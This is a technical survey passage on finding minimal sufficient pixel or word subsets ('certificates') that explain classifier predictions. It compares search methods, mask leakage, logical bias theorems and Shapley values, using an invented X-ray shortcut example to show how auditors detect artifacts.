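In 2018, Carter and colleagues devised a search for sufficient input subsets that works on any kind of input and requires the model's confidence to reach a minimum τ. The search first masks features one at a time until none are left, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It then restores them in reverse order and stops as soon as the confidence reaches τ. To find more subsets, it masks the first one permanently and repeats the process on the other features, until those remaining no longer reach τ together.

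The search masks every feature before it builds the set because confidence can dip below τ and recover later. If it stopped at the first dip, as input reduction does, it could miss a much smaller set. Carter and colleagues prove that masking all the sets it finds brings the confidence below τ. But if the model isn't monotonic, a subset of the remaining features might still be sufficient on its own, so the list of sets may be incomplete.

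Finding one set among p features takes about p²/2 queries. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels needs about 525,000, and the search took 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels would need about four billion. In 2020, Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS, which uses the gradient to choose 100 pixels to mask at once and takes about 900 gradient calculations per photograph. The final set still has to pass the confidence test, but it may include individual pixels that aren't needed to pass it.

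### Masking regions

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe ReX, a search that starts with large regions and works down to pixels:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, and query the model on every combination of them with the rest masked.
2. Give each rectangle a score called *responsibility*. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that suffices alone scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each of them scores 1/5.
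3. Divide the rectangles of the smallest sufficient combination again in the same way. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, keep one whole while dividing the other.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores for each pixel.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore the pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

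ReX took about six seconds per image on one graphics processor. Its speed depends on the assumption that the most important pixels lie inside the most important regions. Chockler and colleagues say this assumption could fail in principle, and that adversarial images might be a problem, but they have not seen it fail in practice. The assumption makes ReX less likely to find a set of isolated pixels scattered across the image, which the pixel-by-pixel search finds easily.

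| Search | Stops when | Model evaluations | Guarantee, for its own fill-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reduction | the label changes | about one forward and backward pass per word | keeps the label |
| Sufficient input subsets | confidence reaches τ | about p²/2 for p features | reaches τ, and no single feature is superfluous |
| Batched Gradient SIS | confidence reaches τ | about p/k gradients, masking k pixels at a time | reaches τ |
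| ReX | the label returns | at most proportional to the number of pixels | keeps the label |

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set. ReX has the weakest guarantee against superfluous pixels, since only the last pixel it restores is certain to be needed.

### How people do with what remains

For each task, Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced versions of 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. They then repeated the experiment with models fine-tuned to be less confident on reduced inputs.

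| Task | People, original input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The models still answered correctly on every reduced input, because the search never allows the answer to change. People did much worse on most of the reduced inputs. When asked to choose between a reduced input and the same number of randomly chosen words, they had little preference on SQuAD and SNLI.

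The SNLI results are less dramatic than the others. Averaged over the three labels, people's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The workers may have tended to answer "contradiction" when a hypothesis made no sense, which would explain why they did worse than chance on entailment. But a habit that applied equally to all three labels could not raise the average above 33%, so the fragments must have kept some meaning.

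For images, Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to the 5% of pixels that best supported a network's prediction. Their accuracy averaged 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing, and rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. The networks scored between 92.5% and 94.8% on test images with only 5% of their pixels, about as well as on whole images, and were on average slightly more confident. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

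The comparison favors the networks because the search chose pixels to suit the network being tested. Other trained networks offer a fairer comparison, and they scored 25.8% to 29.2% on one network's pixels, not far above people's 19%. The people saw a different sample of images, all of which the networks had classified confidently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, much of the gap between 19% and 95% seems to come from testing a network on pixels chosen for it, since other networks also scored low.

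Carter and colleagues also ran Batched Gradient SIS on ImageNet with the Inception v3 network. On average, 9.1% of a photograph was enough for 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Some sets looked like spurious certificates that a person could recognize. For a pizza, the set was mostly the rim of the plate and the table; for a giant panda, it included bamboo; and for a traffic light, it was made up of sky.

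### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Feng and colleagues blame such results mainly on overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer to a normal question, but it doesn't teach the model to be unsure when the question is broken. As the search removes words, the input becomes less like the training data and the model's confidence becomes unreliable.

In one of their examples, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The search removed "Broncos" first. The question no longer identified a team, but the model still chose the Broncos' practice site with the same confidence. Only one word was missing, so this input was not very strange. The model may have ignored the team's name in the full question too, which would be a shortcut. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers"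 would test that directly.

To treat the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum covers normal training examples x with their correct answers y and rewards accuracy. The second covers reduced examples x̃ and rewards entropy (H), which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the possible answers. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

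Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed (from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD, for example). The average reduced length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI, and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not have this effect, so the models had not simply learned to give low confidence on all short inputs.

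This is good evidence that the models didn't need to be able to answer from "did" to answer normal questions. It doesn't show that they stopped using shortcuts, since they might have kept the same cues and learned only to doubt certain fragments. The SNLI hypotheses remained very short, and SNLI has well-known annotation artifacts.

Masking causes a similar problem in image experiments. Carter and colleagues found that networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 images did no better than chance on a random 5% of the pixels, but new networks trained on such images reached 50% to 54% accuracy. On ImageNet, Inception v3 classified 0.75% of images correctly from a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 64.5% after training on such images. The random pixels therefore contained plenty of information, and the original networks failed because they had not been trained on images with so much missing. When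 a search tries half a million masked images and keeps the ones that preserve high confidence, some of what it finds may be quirks in how the network responds to masks.

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies, and both produced larger sufficient sets. One was averaging several networks. The other was *input dropout*, which hides a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. Dropout also raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images by about 5 to 6 points. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts spurious signals. But it also gets a network used to missing pixels, and on Feng and colleagues' account that alone should make the sets larger.

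### Retraining on the selected pixels

To check whether overconfidence could explain their results, Carter and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence to match its accuracy. The average set at 99% confidence then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image for ResNet18 and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence. These results are weak evidence against the overconfidence explanation, because the adjustment rescales confidence on all inputs alike. Feng and colleagues had already pointed out that it does not correct overconfidence on particular inputs, such as reduced ones.

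Their main evidence is the retraining test. They reasoned that if the selected pixels supported a label only through a quirk of one network, a new network shouldn't be able to learn from them. They reduced every training and test image to the 5% of pixels that one network's search had ranked highest, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks from scratch.

| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
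|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (92.5% on whole images) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 (95.2% on whole images) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 (93.7% on whole images) | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| random choice | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues blame CIFAR-10 rather than the network that chose the pixels, because networks of every design could learn from each set of pixels. If they are right, better-calibrated confidence would not solve the problem.

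But the accuracies in the table depend much more on which network chose the pixels than on which one learned from them. ResNet20 reached 92.5% with whole images and 94.9% with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. Removing 95% of every image is unlikely to make a network more accurate by itself. ResNet18's own predictions guided the choice of pixels, even in the test images, so the choice probably revealed something about those predictions.

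### Mask leakage

The answer can reach a new network through *mask leakage*, where the position or shape of the selected features reveals the label, whatever the features contain. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a search keeps only the object's pixels. The new network can then solve the task by detecting which side isn't blank, even if every visible pixel is the same colour.

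Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, used feature attributions to mark the most important pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting black-and-white masks, without the images' pixel values. Across eight attribution methods, the highest accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

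They explain the effect with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking and filling in. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurately a new network can classify the masked images. The first term on the right is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what a retraining test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is what the mask still adds for someone who has seen the masked image. If every missing pixel has the same recognizable value, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the filled-in pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill-in value was fixed.

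To fix this, they estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise. A pixel directly beside the missing one gets a weight of 1/6 and a diagonal neighbour 1/12. This makes the mask much harder to recover. It also made evaluations of attribution methods more consistent. Previously, ranking the methods by removing the most important pixels first gave results unrelated to ranking them by removing the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the new fill-in rule, the correlation was 0.61.

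Later papers disagree about how completely this remedy solves the problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says the remedy prevents a model from predicting the class from the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that merely blurring the attribution maps still lowered the measured accuracy in most comparisons, so the geometry of the mask still mattered. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a separate test that uses the remedy because the standard tests can leak.

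Carter and colleagues used a fixed fill-in value, so their new networks could probably see exactly which pixels the search had kept. The random subsets in their comparison don't control for this, because a random mask contains no information about the class. The difference between about 50% and more than 92% therefore combines the effects of better pixels and informative positions. Carter and colleagues did not train a network on the masks alone, which would have shown how much the positions contributed. The result from Rong and colleagues makes a large contribution plausible, but their masks came from other methods, and a mask may also reveal the class by tracing the outline of a horse or a ship.

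The random subsets are better evidence of real patterns in the data, because random positions cannot encode the answer, but they don't show that the patterns are spurious. A random 5% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 51 pixels, enough to reveal a blue sky or a green frog. On ImageNet, a random 10% is nearly 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a full 95 × 95 image. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on pixels chosen by the search and 64.5% with random ones, but random pixels gave slightly better top-five accuracy (85.4% against 83.7%). High accuracy on a tenth of the pixels is therefore weak evidence that ImageNet contains nonsensical shortcuts. The problem of selections that encode the answer also arises in models trained to choose their own evidence.

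### Do other models accept the same sets?

If the sets reflect patterns that networks normally learn from a dataset, one network's set should also work for another network trained on whole images. The second network isn't retrained for this test, so it can't learn a code in the mask. On CIFAR-10, most of the sets' effect was specific to one network. Other networks' accuracy on the sets was still well above the 10% that such networks reached on random pixels, so the sets contain some shared evidence.

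Carter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, each enough to predict the class, and that each network happens to learn some of them. That is possible, but leakage may have inflated the retraining result, and without that result there is little evidence to show whether each network learned its own selection of real patterns or just its own quirks.

The results differ for text. Feng and colleagues took 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses from one model and gave them to a model of another design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This agreement is hard to attribute to one model's quirks, but the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses could easily explain it.

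Longpre and colleagues examined this more thoroughly for question answering. They measured the overlap between two reduced questions as the number of words they shared divided by the number of words that appeared in either. For two models that differed only in their random initialization, the average overlap was 57%, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions. For models of different designs, it was 26% to 32%. Reduced questions from models trained on different datasets also shared more words than expected by chance, and a model trained on one dataset could often answer reduced questions from another. On average, these questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened and full questions.

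Their results count against simple versions of both explanations. Large pretrained language models are usually better calibrated than older ones, but SQuAD questions could still be cut to 2.32 words on average without changing BERT's prediction, and BERT was more confident on the short version 85% of the time. Biases specific to one dataset don't explain the results well either, since they should not carry over to other datasets. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the reduced questions may contain generally useful signals that people can't interpret.

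To test this, they trained models with a penalty for confidence on reduced questions, similar to the one Feng and colleagues had used. People could then answer more of the reduced questions, but the models became slightly worse on other datasets, by 2.7 points on average. The effect varied so much between datasets that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. Making the reduced inputs more readable therefore does not guarantee a better model.

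A cue that works on several datasets may still be a shortcut, just as a chest drain predicts a pneumothorax at every hospital. In all these datasets, the answer was a phrase in the accompanying passage. A model that picks the passage's most prominent name or date could do fairly well on all of them while hardly using the question.

### Smaller or larger sets for mistakes

If a small set means that a prediction rests on too little evidence, the sets should be smaller for images the model misclassifies. Carter and colleagues found this for all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, at every confidence threshold they tried. The networks were less confident on the images they misclassified, which should have made those sets larger, so lower confidence can't explain the result.

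Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet images with 15 models of five designs. On the half of the images with known labels, every model's average set was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. After allowing for differences between models, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the image area. They suggest using set size as a warning sign after a classification, but a warning based on Carter and colleagues' results would flag images with small sets instead of large ones. The effect is small compared with the differences between models, whose average sets ranged from 5.0% to 25% of the image.

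The fill-in rule probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both groups replaced missing pixels with zero after preprocessing, which is usually close to an average colour.

The stopping rule is a better candidate for explaining the disagreement. Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence, so they could include only images that reached it when whole. A mistake made with 99% confidence may well come from one strong, misleading cue, which can be small. ReX requires only that the label rank first, so it also includes uncertain mistakes where two classes are nearly tied. In those cases, ReX may have to restore much of the image before the same label ranks first again. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the groups also used different datasets and networks, so the disagreement could disappear if someone ran both searches on the same images.

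The search method affects the size of the set found. On Inception v3 with ImageNet images, Carter and colleagues' Batched Gradient SIS needed 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence, while ReX needed 23.9% just to keep the label. The different stopping rules can't explain this gap, because any set that gives a class 90% confidence also keeps the label, so the smallest set that keeps the label can't be larger than the smallest set that reaches 90% confidence. Part of the gap may come from Carter and colleagues' use of only confidently classified images, or from differences between the two trained versions of the network. But ReX probably also missed smaller sets, especially scattered ones.

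Set size therefore depends on how well the search suits the model and how well the model handles masked images. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake think that the largest models' very small sets may indicate overfitting, but also that Inception's large sets may mean it handles masked images poorly. A small set could come from a narrow shortcut or from a robust model that can recognize a seashell from a fragment.

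### Where the sets lie

The two groups also seem to disagree about where in the image the sets lie. Carter and colleagues found that the ImageNet sets were concentrated along the image borders, and concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake cite earlier tests in which ReX's sets almost always fell inside or overlapped a human-drawn outline of the object.

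Carter and colleagues' own checks give reason to doubt the border finding. On CIFAR-10, the original search put many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. Batched Gradient SIS, the method they had used on ImageNet, produced sets concentrated at the edges on CIFAR-10 where the original search had not. They correctly point out that every set passed the confidence test, whichever search found it. But that shows only that border pixels can be enough, not that the network mainly uses them when it sees the whole photograph.

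Merely overlapping the object is a low standard for a set to meet. Chockler and colleagues found that, on PASCAL VOC, between 55% and 64% of the pixels in ReX's sets were inside the object's outline, depending on the model. That is far more than chance would produce if the objects filled only a modest part of each picture, but more than a third of the pixels were still outside the outline. ReX also looks for compact regions, which favours objects over scattered background pixels.

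The two findings can both be true, because one image often has several sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues show four separate sets in a photograph of a starfish. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a sliver of the rear one. An auditor who saw only one set might therefore see the starfish and miss a watermark that is also sufficient. ReX can look for additional sets, although Kelly and colleagues found none in their images of brain scans and skin lesions.

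The minimal sets also differ between models. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake compared the best model of each design using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. On images that all the models classified correctly, the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in set size partly explain these low averages. A set covering 5.4% of an image, the average for EVA Giant, can't score above 0.38 against one covering 23%, the average for Inception V4, even if it lies entirely inside the larger set. The average for those two models was 0.14, so they mostly relied on different pixels. An artifact that appears in one model's certificate may therefore be missing from another's, even when both were trained on the same photographs.

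## What sufficient sets can prove about a model's use of a shortcut

Because one image can have several certificates, an auditor who finds a certificate without an artifact has not cleared the model. An invented classifier makes it easier to see what does follow. It uses three yes/no features of a chest X-ray: a hospital tag (T), a hazy white area in the lung called an opacity (O), and fluid-filled lung tissue called consolidation (C). Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model answers "pneumonia" when

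2T + O + C ≥ 2.

The tag, which is the artifact, reaches the threshold alone, while the two medical signs reach it only together. The table lists the certificates for every possible patient under the strictest fill-in rule, where the features outside the set may take any value.

| Tag | Opacity | Consolidation | Answer | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | pneumonia | {T} and {O, C} |
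| yes | yes | no | pneumonia | {T} |
| yes | no | yes | pneumonia | {T} |
| yes | no | no | pneumonia | {T} |
| no | yes | yes | pneumonia | {O, C} |
| no | yes | no | healthy | {T, C} |
| no | no | yes | healthy | {T, O} |
| no | no | no | healthy | {T, O} and {T, C} |

A certificate fixes its features at that patient's values, so {T, C} in a "healthy" row means no tag and no consolidation.

### The order of deletion

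For the patient with all three features, a simple deletion search tries to drop each feature once and keeps it only if the rest would no longer be sufficient. If the search tries T first, it drops the tag because O and C still add up to 2. It can't drop anything else, so it returns {O, C}, which looks like a radiologist's reasoning. This happens in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the search tries O or C first and returns {T}.

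In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) ran such a search on small neural networks that told two handwritten digits apart. Their program tried the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, produced different certificates for the same digit. All of the certificates were correct, and the researchers suggest trying several orders to find explanations that are easier to interpret.

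Starting the search by trying to drop the edges of an image is risky for anyone looking for shortcuts. Hospital tags tend to be near the edge of an X-ray, so this search will drop the tag whenever the lungs alone are enough for the model's prediction. An auditor who suspects a tag should try to drop the medical evidence first.

### Choosing which images to explain

A healthy patient with a tag has a score of 2, so the model predicts "pneumonia". {T} is the only certificate, so every order of deletion returns it. The same is true of tagged patients with only one of the medical signs.

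Among tagged patients, a search can miss the tag only in those with all three features. It is therefore better to explain images where the proper evidence is weak or absent than clear cases of the disease that the model got right. False alarms are a good place to look for them. If the artifact nearly always accompanies the disease, the dataset will contain few images with weak or absent evidence, and the auditor may have to make some by adding the artifact to images of healthy patients, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars.

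Another approach is to look at the certificates for "healthy", since every one in the table includes the absence of a tag. But this works only if the fill-in rule sometimes adds a tag where there was none. If masking a feature makes it absent, "healthy" is the default answer, and the search returns the empty set.

### What one certificate proves

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, worked out what certificates prove about features that a classifier should not use. They had in mind *protected features*, such as a college applicant's gender or hometown, but the logic is the same for artifacts. They call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. For yes/no features and the strictest fill-in rule, they prove two results:

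- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its certificates contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when some certificate, for some decision, contains a protected feature.

The proof for decisions has two cases. If at least one certificate contains no artifact, changing the artifacts leaves that certificate intact, so the decision stays the same. If every certificate contains an artifact, the other features aren't sufficient together, because otherwise they could be reduced to a certificate without artifacts. Some change to the artifacts must therefore change the decision.

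The proof for classifiers starts with a certificate that contains an artifact. Because the certificate is minimal, removing the artifact leaves a set that is not sufficient, so some input matches that set but gets a different label. Giving that input the artifact completes the certificate and changes the input's label to the one the certificate guarantees. The model therefore gives different labels to two inputs that differ only in the artifact.

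For the patient with all three features, {O, C} proves that the answer doesn't depend on the tag, but {T} proves that the classifier is still biased. We can also use {T} to find an example of the bias. Because {T} is minimal, the empty set isn't sufficient, so some patient must get the answer "healthy". One such patient has none of the three features, and adding a tag changes that patient's diagnosis to pneumonia.

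One spurious certificate is therefore enough to show that the model uses the artifact, but a certificate without artifacts shows only that the decision it explains did not need them. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with an invented admissions classifier that has five features, of which only coming from a rich hometown is protected. An applicant called Robin has five certificates, three of which include the hometown, so a program that returned one at random would omit it 40% of the time. Another applicant, April, does not come from a rich hometown, and neither of her two certificates includes that feature, so even a complete list of them would not reveal the classifier's bias.

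*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends this work from testing one decision at a time to describing all of a classifier's biased decisions. The pneumonia model's answer depends on the tag for every patient except those with both an opacity and consolidation.

However, the definition of a biased classifier is very broad, because a single biased decision is enough, even on an input that will never occur. If a neural network gives a corner pixel any weight, there may be some borderline image where that pixel changes the decision. The theorem would then count the network as biased with respect to that pixel, although the pixel might never affect a real patient. Finding out whether a shortcut matters still requires counting how many realistic inputs it affects.

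This reasoning only partly holds with a fixed baseline. A certificate that includes the tag still proves that the model gives different answers to two inputs that differ only in the tag. But those inputs are masked images, and the model may respond to a tag on a blank field without responding to one on a real X-ray. A certificate without the tag no longer rules out use of the tag even in that one decision, because the search tested the certificate against only one background.

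### Relevant features and removal tests

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one certificate. A feature is *necessary* if it belongs to every certificate. For the patient with all three features, the tag is relevant but not necessary. For the healthy patient with a tag, the tag is necessary and the medical features are irrelevant.

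If there is only one artifact, a decision is biased exactly when the artifact is necessary. With several artifacts, a decision can be biased even though none of them is necessary. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of Bob, whom a college admits despite a failed entrance exam. His certificates are good grades plus being male, and good grades plus a rich hometown. Changing only his gender or only his hometown would not affect the decision, but changing both would lead to a rejection. Tests that remove one artifact at a time could likewise miss a model's reliance on two artifacts in an X-ray, such as a metal token and a typed date, as they did with the two clues in Alavi's model.

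Removal tests are used to find a *contrastive set*, a minimal set of features that could change the answer if they varied while everything else stayed fixed. For the patient with all three features, the contrastive sets are {T, O} and {T, C}. Certificates and contrastive sets determine each other. A set of fixed features is insufficient exactly when it leaves out every feature of some contrastive set, so a sufficient set must include at least one feature from each contrastive set. The certificates are the minimal sets that do this. For this patient, they are {T} and {O, C}.

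It follows that a feature belongs to some certificate exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. A removal test can detect the tag even in an image where the tag isn't necessary, provided the test removes features in combination. Covering only the tag or only the opacity doesn't change the answer, but covering both does, which proves that the tag is relevant.

Removing several features at once can also hide their influence. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes when Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. If all three are present, removing any one of them changes the output, but removing X and Y together does not, although the output then has a different certificate. An auditor who removed all the marks from an image at once might miss their influence in the same way.

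### How many certificates there are, and the cost of finding them

To rule out a model's use of a shortcut completely, an auditor would need every certificate for every decision. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that even one decision can have exponentially many certificates, so listing them all is impractical.

Finding even one certificate is hard. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) cites the result that checking whether a set is sufficient under the strictest rule is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample proves that a set is not sufficient, but no known method can always confirm sufficiency quickly. A deletion search needs one sufficiency check per feature, and finding the smallest certificate can take exponentially many checks.

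In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on tables with 9 to 32 features, the solver usually found a certificate in under a second. For three of the 12 datasets, though, 30 minutes was not enough to find a smallest certificate for every row. For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, one certificate took 53 seconds on average and covered 64% of the image. The solver did not find a smallest certificate for any digit within an hour, even though the networks had only one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and were far smaller than modern image classifiers.

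Marques-Silva lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among the simpler models for which one certificate is easy to compute. Darwiche and Hirth compute a single formula, the *complete reason*, that represents all the certificates without listing them. For the patient with all three features, it is "T, or both O and C". Once the classifier has been converted into a suitable logical circuit, computing this formula and checking whether the decision is biased both take time proportional to the circuit's size. The conversion is the hard step, because the circuit can be exponentially large.

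Faster heuristic methods don't guarantee that the sets they return are sufficient, and Marques-Silva mentions an explanation that fitted both an approved and a declined loan application. Such a set isn't sufficient, so the theorems don't apply to it.

### Several certificates in real photographs

The pneumonia model was built to have two certificates for one patient. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in VGGNet, a standard network, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and blanked or blurred those outside a chosen set. A set counted as sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. In one photograph of a goldfinch, each of three different regions was enough for the network to identify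 the bird confidently.

It is unclear how many photographs have more than one certificate, because the published figures disagree. One table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping certificates per photograph, with two as the most common number. In another, 79% of photographs have only one and 18% have at least two. Even 18% would make multiple certificates common, and the true share is probably higher, because more thorough searches found more certificates and the 18% figure excludes certificates that share patches. When the researchers allowed an overlap of one patch, the share of photographs with only one certificate fell to 59%.

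*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs in which a small patch was enough for the network to identify the object, yet removing the patch did not lower the network's confidence. The same is true of the tag in the patient with all three features.

One response is to look for patterns in certificates from many images. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, find several certificates per image, translate the regions into named parts such as "beak" and "wing", and combine the results into rules for a whole class. Their program repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most remaining images until none remain. This keeps the list of rules short but can leave out a shortcut. If every patient the pneumonia model labels sick has both medical signs, the rule {O, C} covers all of them, and the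 program stops without listing {T}.

Rathore and Tadepalli also experimented with rules about how parts are arranged, such as a head above a body. They removed relations involving the background, which they considered uninformative, and the remaining rules covered fewer images. Someone looking for shortcuts would want to keep the background rules.

### Certificates and Shapley values

Feature attributions give every feature a score, so they might seem to solve the problem of multiple certificates. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. If all features start out missing and are added one at a time, each one changes the output by some amount when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

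For the patient with all three features, we count "pneumonia" as 1 and "healthy" as 0, and treat missing features as absent. The features can be added in six orders. Adding the tag changes the answer in four of them, and adding each medical sign changes it in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for T and 1/6 each for O and C. The tag gets the highest score, whereas a deletion search might have dropped it.

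Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 gives a new model that answers "pneumonia" only if there is a tag and at least one medical sign. The Shapley values for this patient stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, even though only the original model diagnoses pneumonia in healthy patients with a tag. The certificates do distinguish the models, because they change from {T} and {O, C} to {T, O} and {T, C}.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that certificates and Shapley values explain different things and that neither is always enough. One of their invented models gives a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9, and the only certificate is {"very", "good"}.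 The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" had no effect on this review's score, but it ranks above "very" because the model would use it if "good" were missing.

A fallback like this could be a shortcut, and no certificate for the exact score of 0.9 would include it. The result also depends on what the model has to preserve. If the review only needs to score above 0.5, "nice" and "good" are each a certificate on their own.

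Camburu and colleagues also point out that Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient input subsets finds only certificates that share no features, so it misses any that overlap with one it has already found. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" when there is consolidation (C) together with either an opacity (O) or a tag (T). If the search finds {O, C} first, it can no longer use C, so it never finds {T, C}.

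Huang and Marques-Silva are much more critical of Shapley values. They show that exact Shapley values can give importance to features that belong to no certificate, and zero to features that belong to one. In one of their examples, a classifier uses its second feature when the first is 1 and its third feature when the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the only certificate consists of the first two features, so the third is irrelevant. But if missing features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the third feature's Shapley value is 1/8.

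Whether this is an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. It would be misleading to tell the person affected that the third feature influenced the decision. But the classifier does use that feature for other inputs, which matters to someone checking the whole classifier for shortcuts. The opposite failure, giving a relevant artifact a value of zero, is more serious for an audit because the artifact would escape notice. Approximation adds a practical problem, since in Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments the rankings from SHAP, a popular tool that approximates Shapley values, almost never matched the exact ones.

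### When features always occur together

So far, the features outside a certificate could take any value. Restricting them to realistic values avoids combinations that no patient could have, but it can make a feature that the model never uses look sufficient.

Suppose a different model answers "pneumonia" whenever there is a tag and ignores everything else. Tags and opacities always occur together in the data, because the hospital that uses tags sends only patients with opacities. To test whether {O} is sufficient, an auditor fixes the opacity and fills in the rest realistically. Every realistic X-ray with an opacity also has a tag, so the model always answers "pneumonia". The set {O} passes the test, and the model seems to use a proper medical sign.

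The link between opacities and tags can be imperfect. If 95% of X-rays with an opacity have a tag, {O} keeps the label in 95% of realistic completions, which is enough for a method that accepts a set at 95% precision.

A model that uses only the tag and a model that uses only the opacity give identical answers to every X-ray in which the two features appear together or not at all, so no method limited to these realistic inputs can tell the models apart by their answers. Doing so requires testing them on an X-ray that has one feature without the other.

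Logicians have studied this problem in terms of *domain constraints*, rules about which combinations of features can occur. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) check a set only against inputs that satisfy the constraints. They prove that every certificate found without constraints contains one found with them, so constraints never force a longer explanation and sometimes allow a shorter one. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, an explanation that includes the fact that a patient took A doesn't need to add that the patient did not take B.

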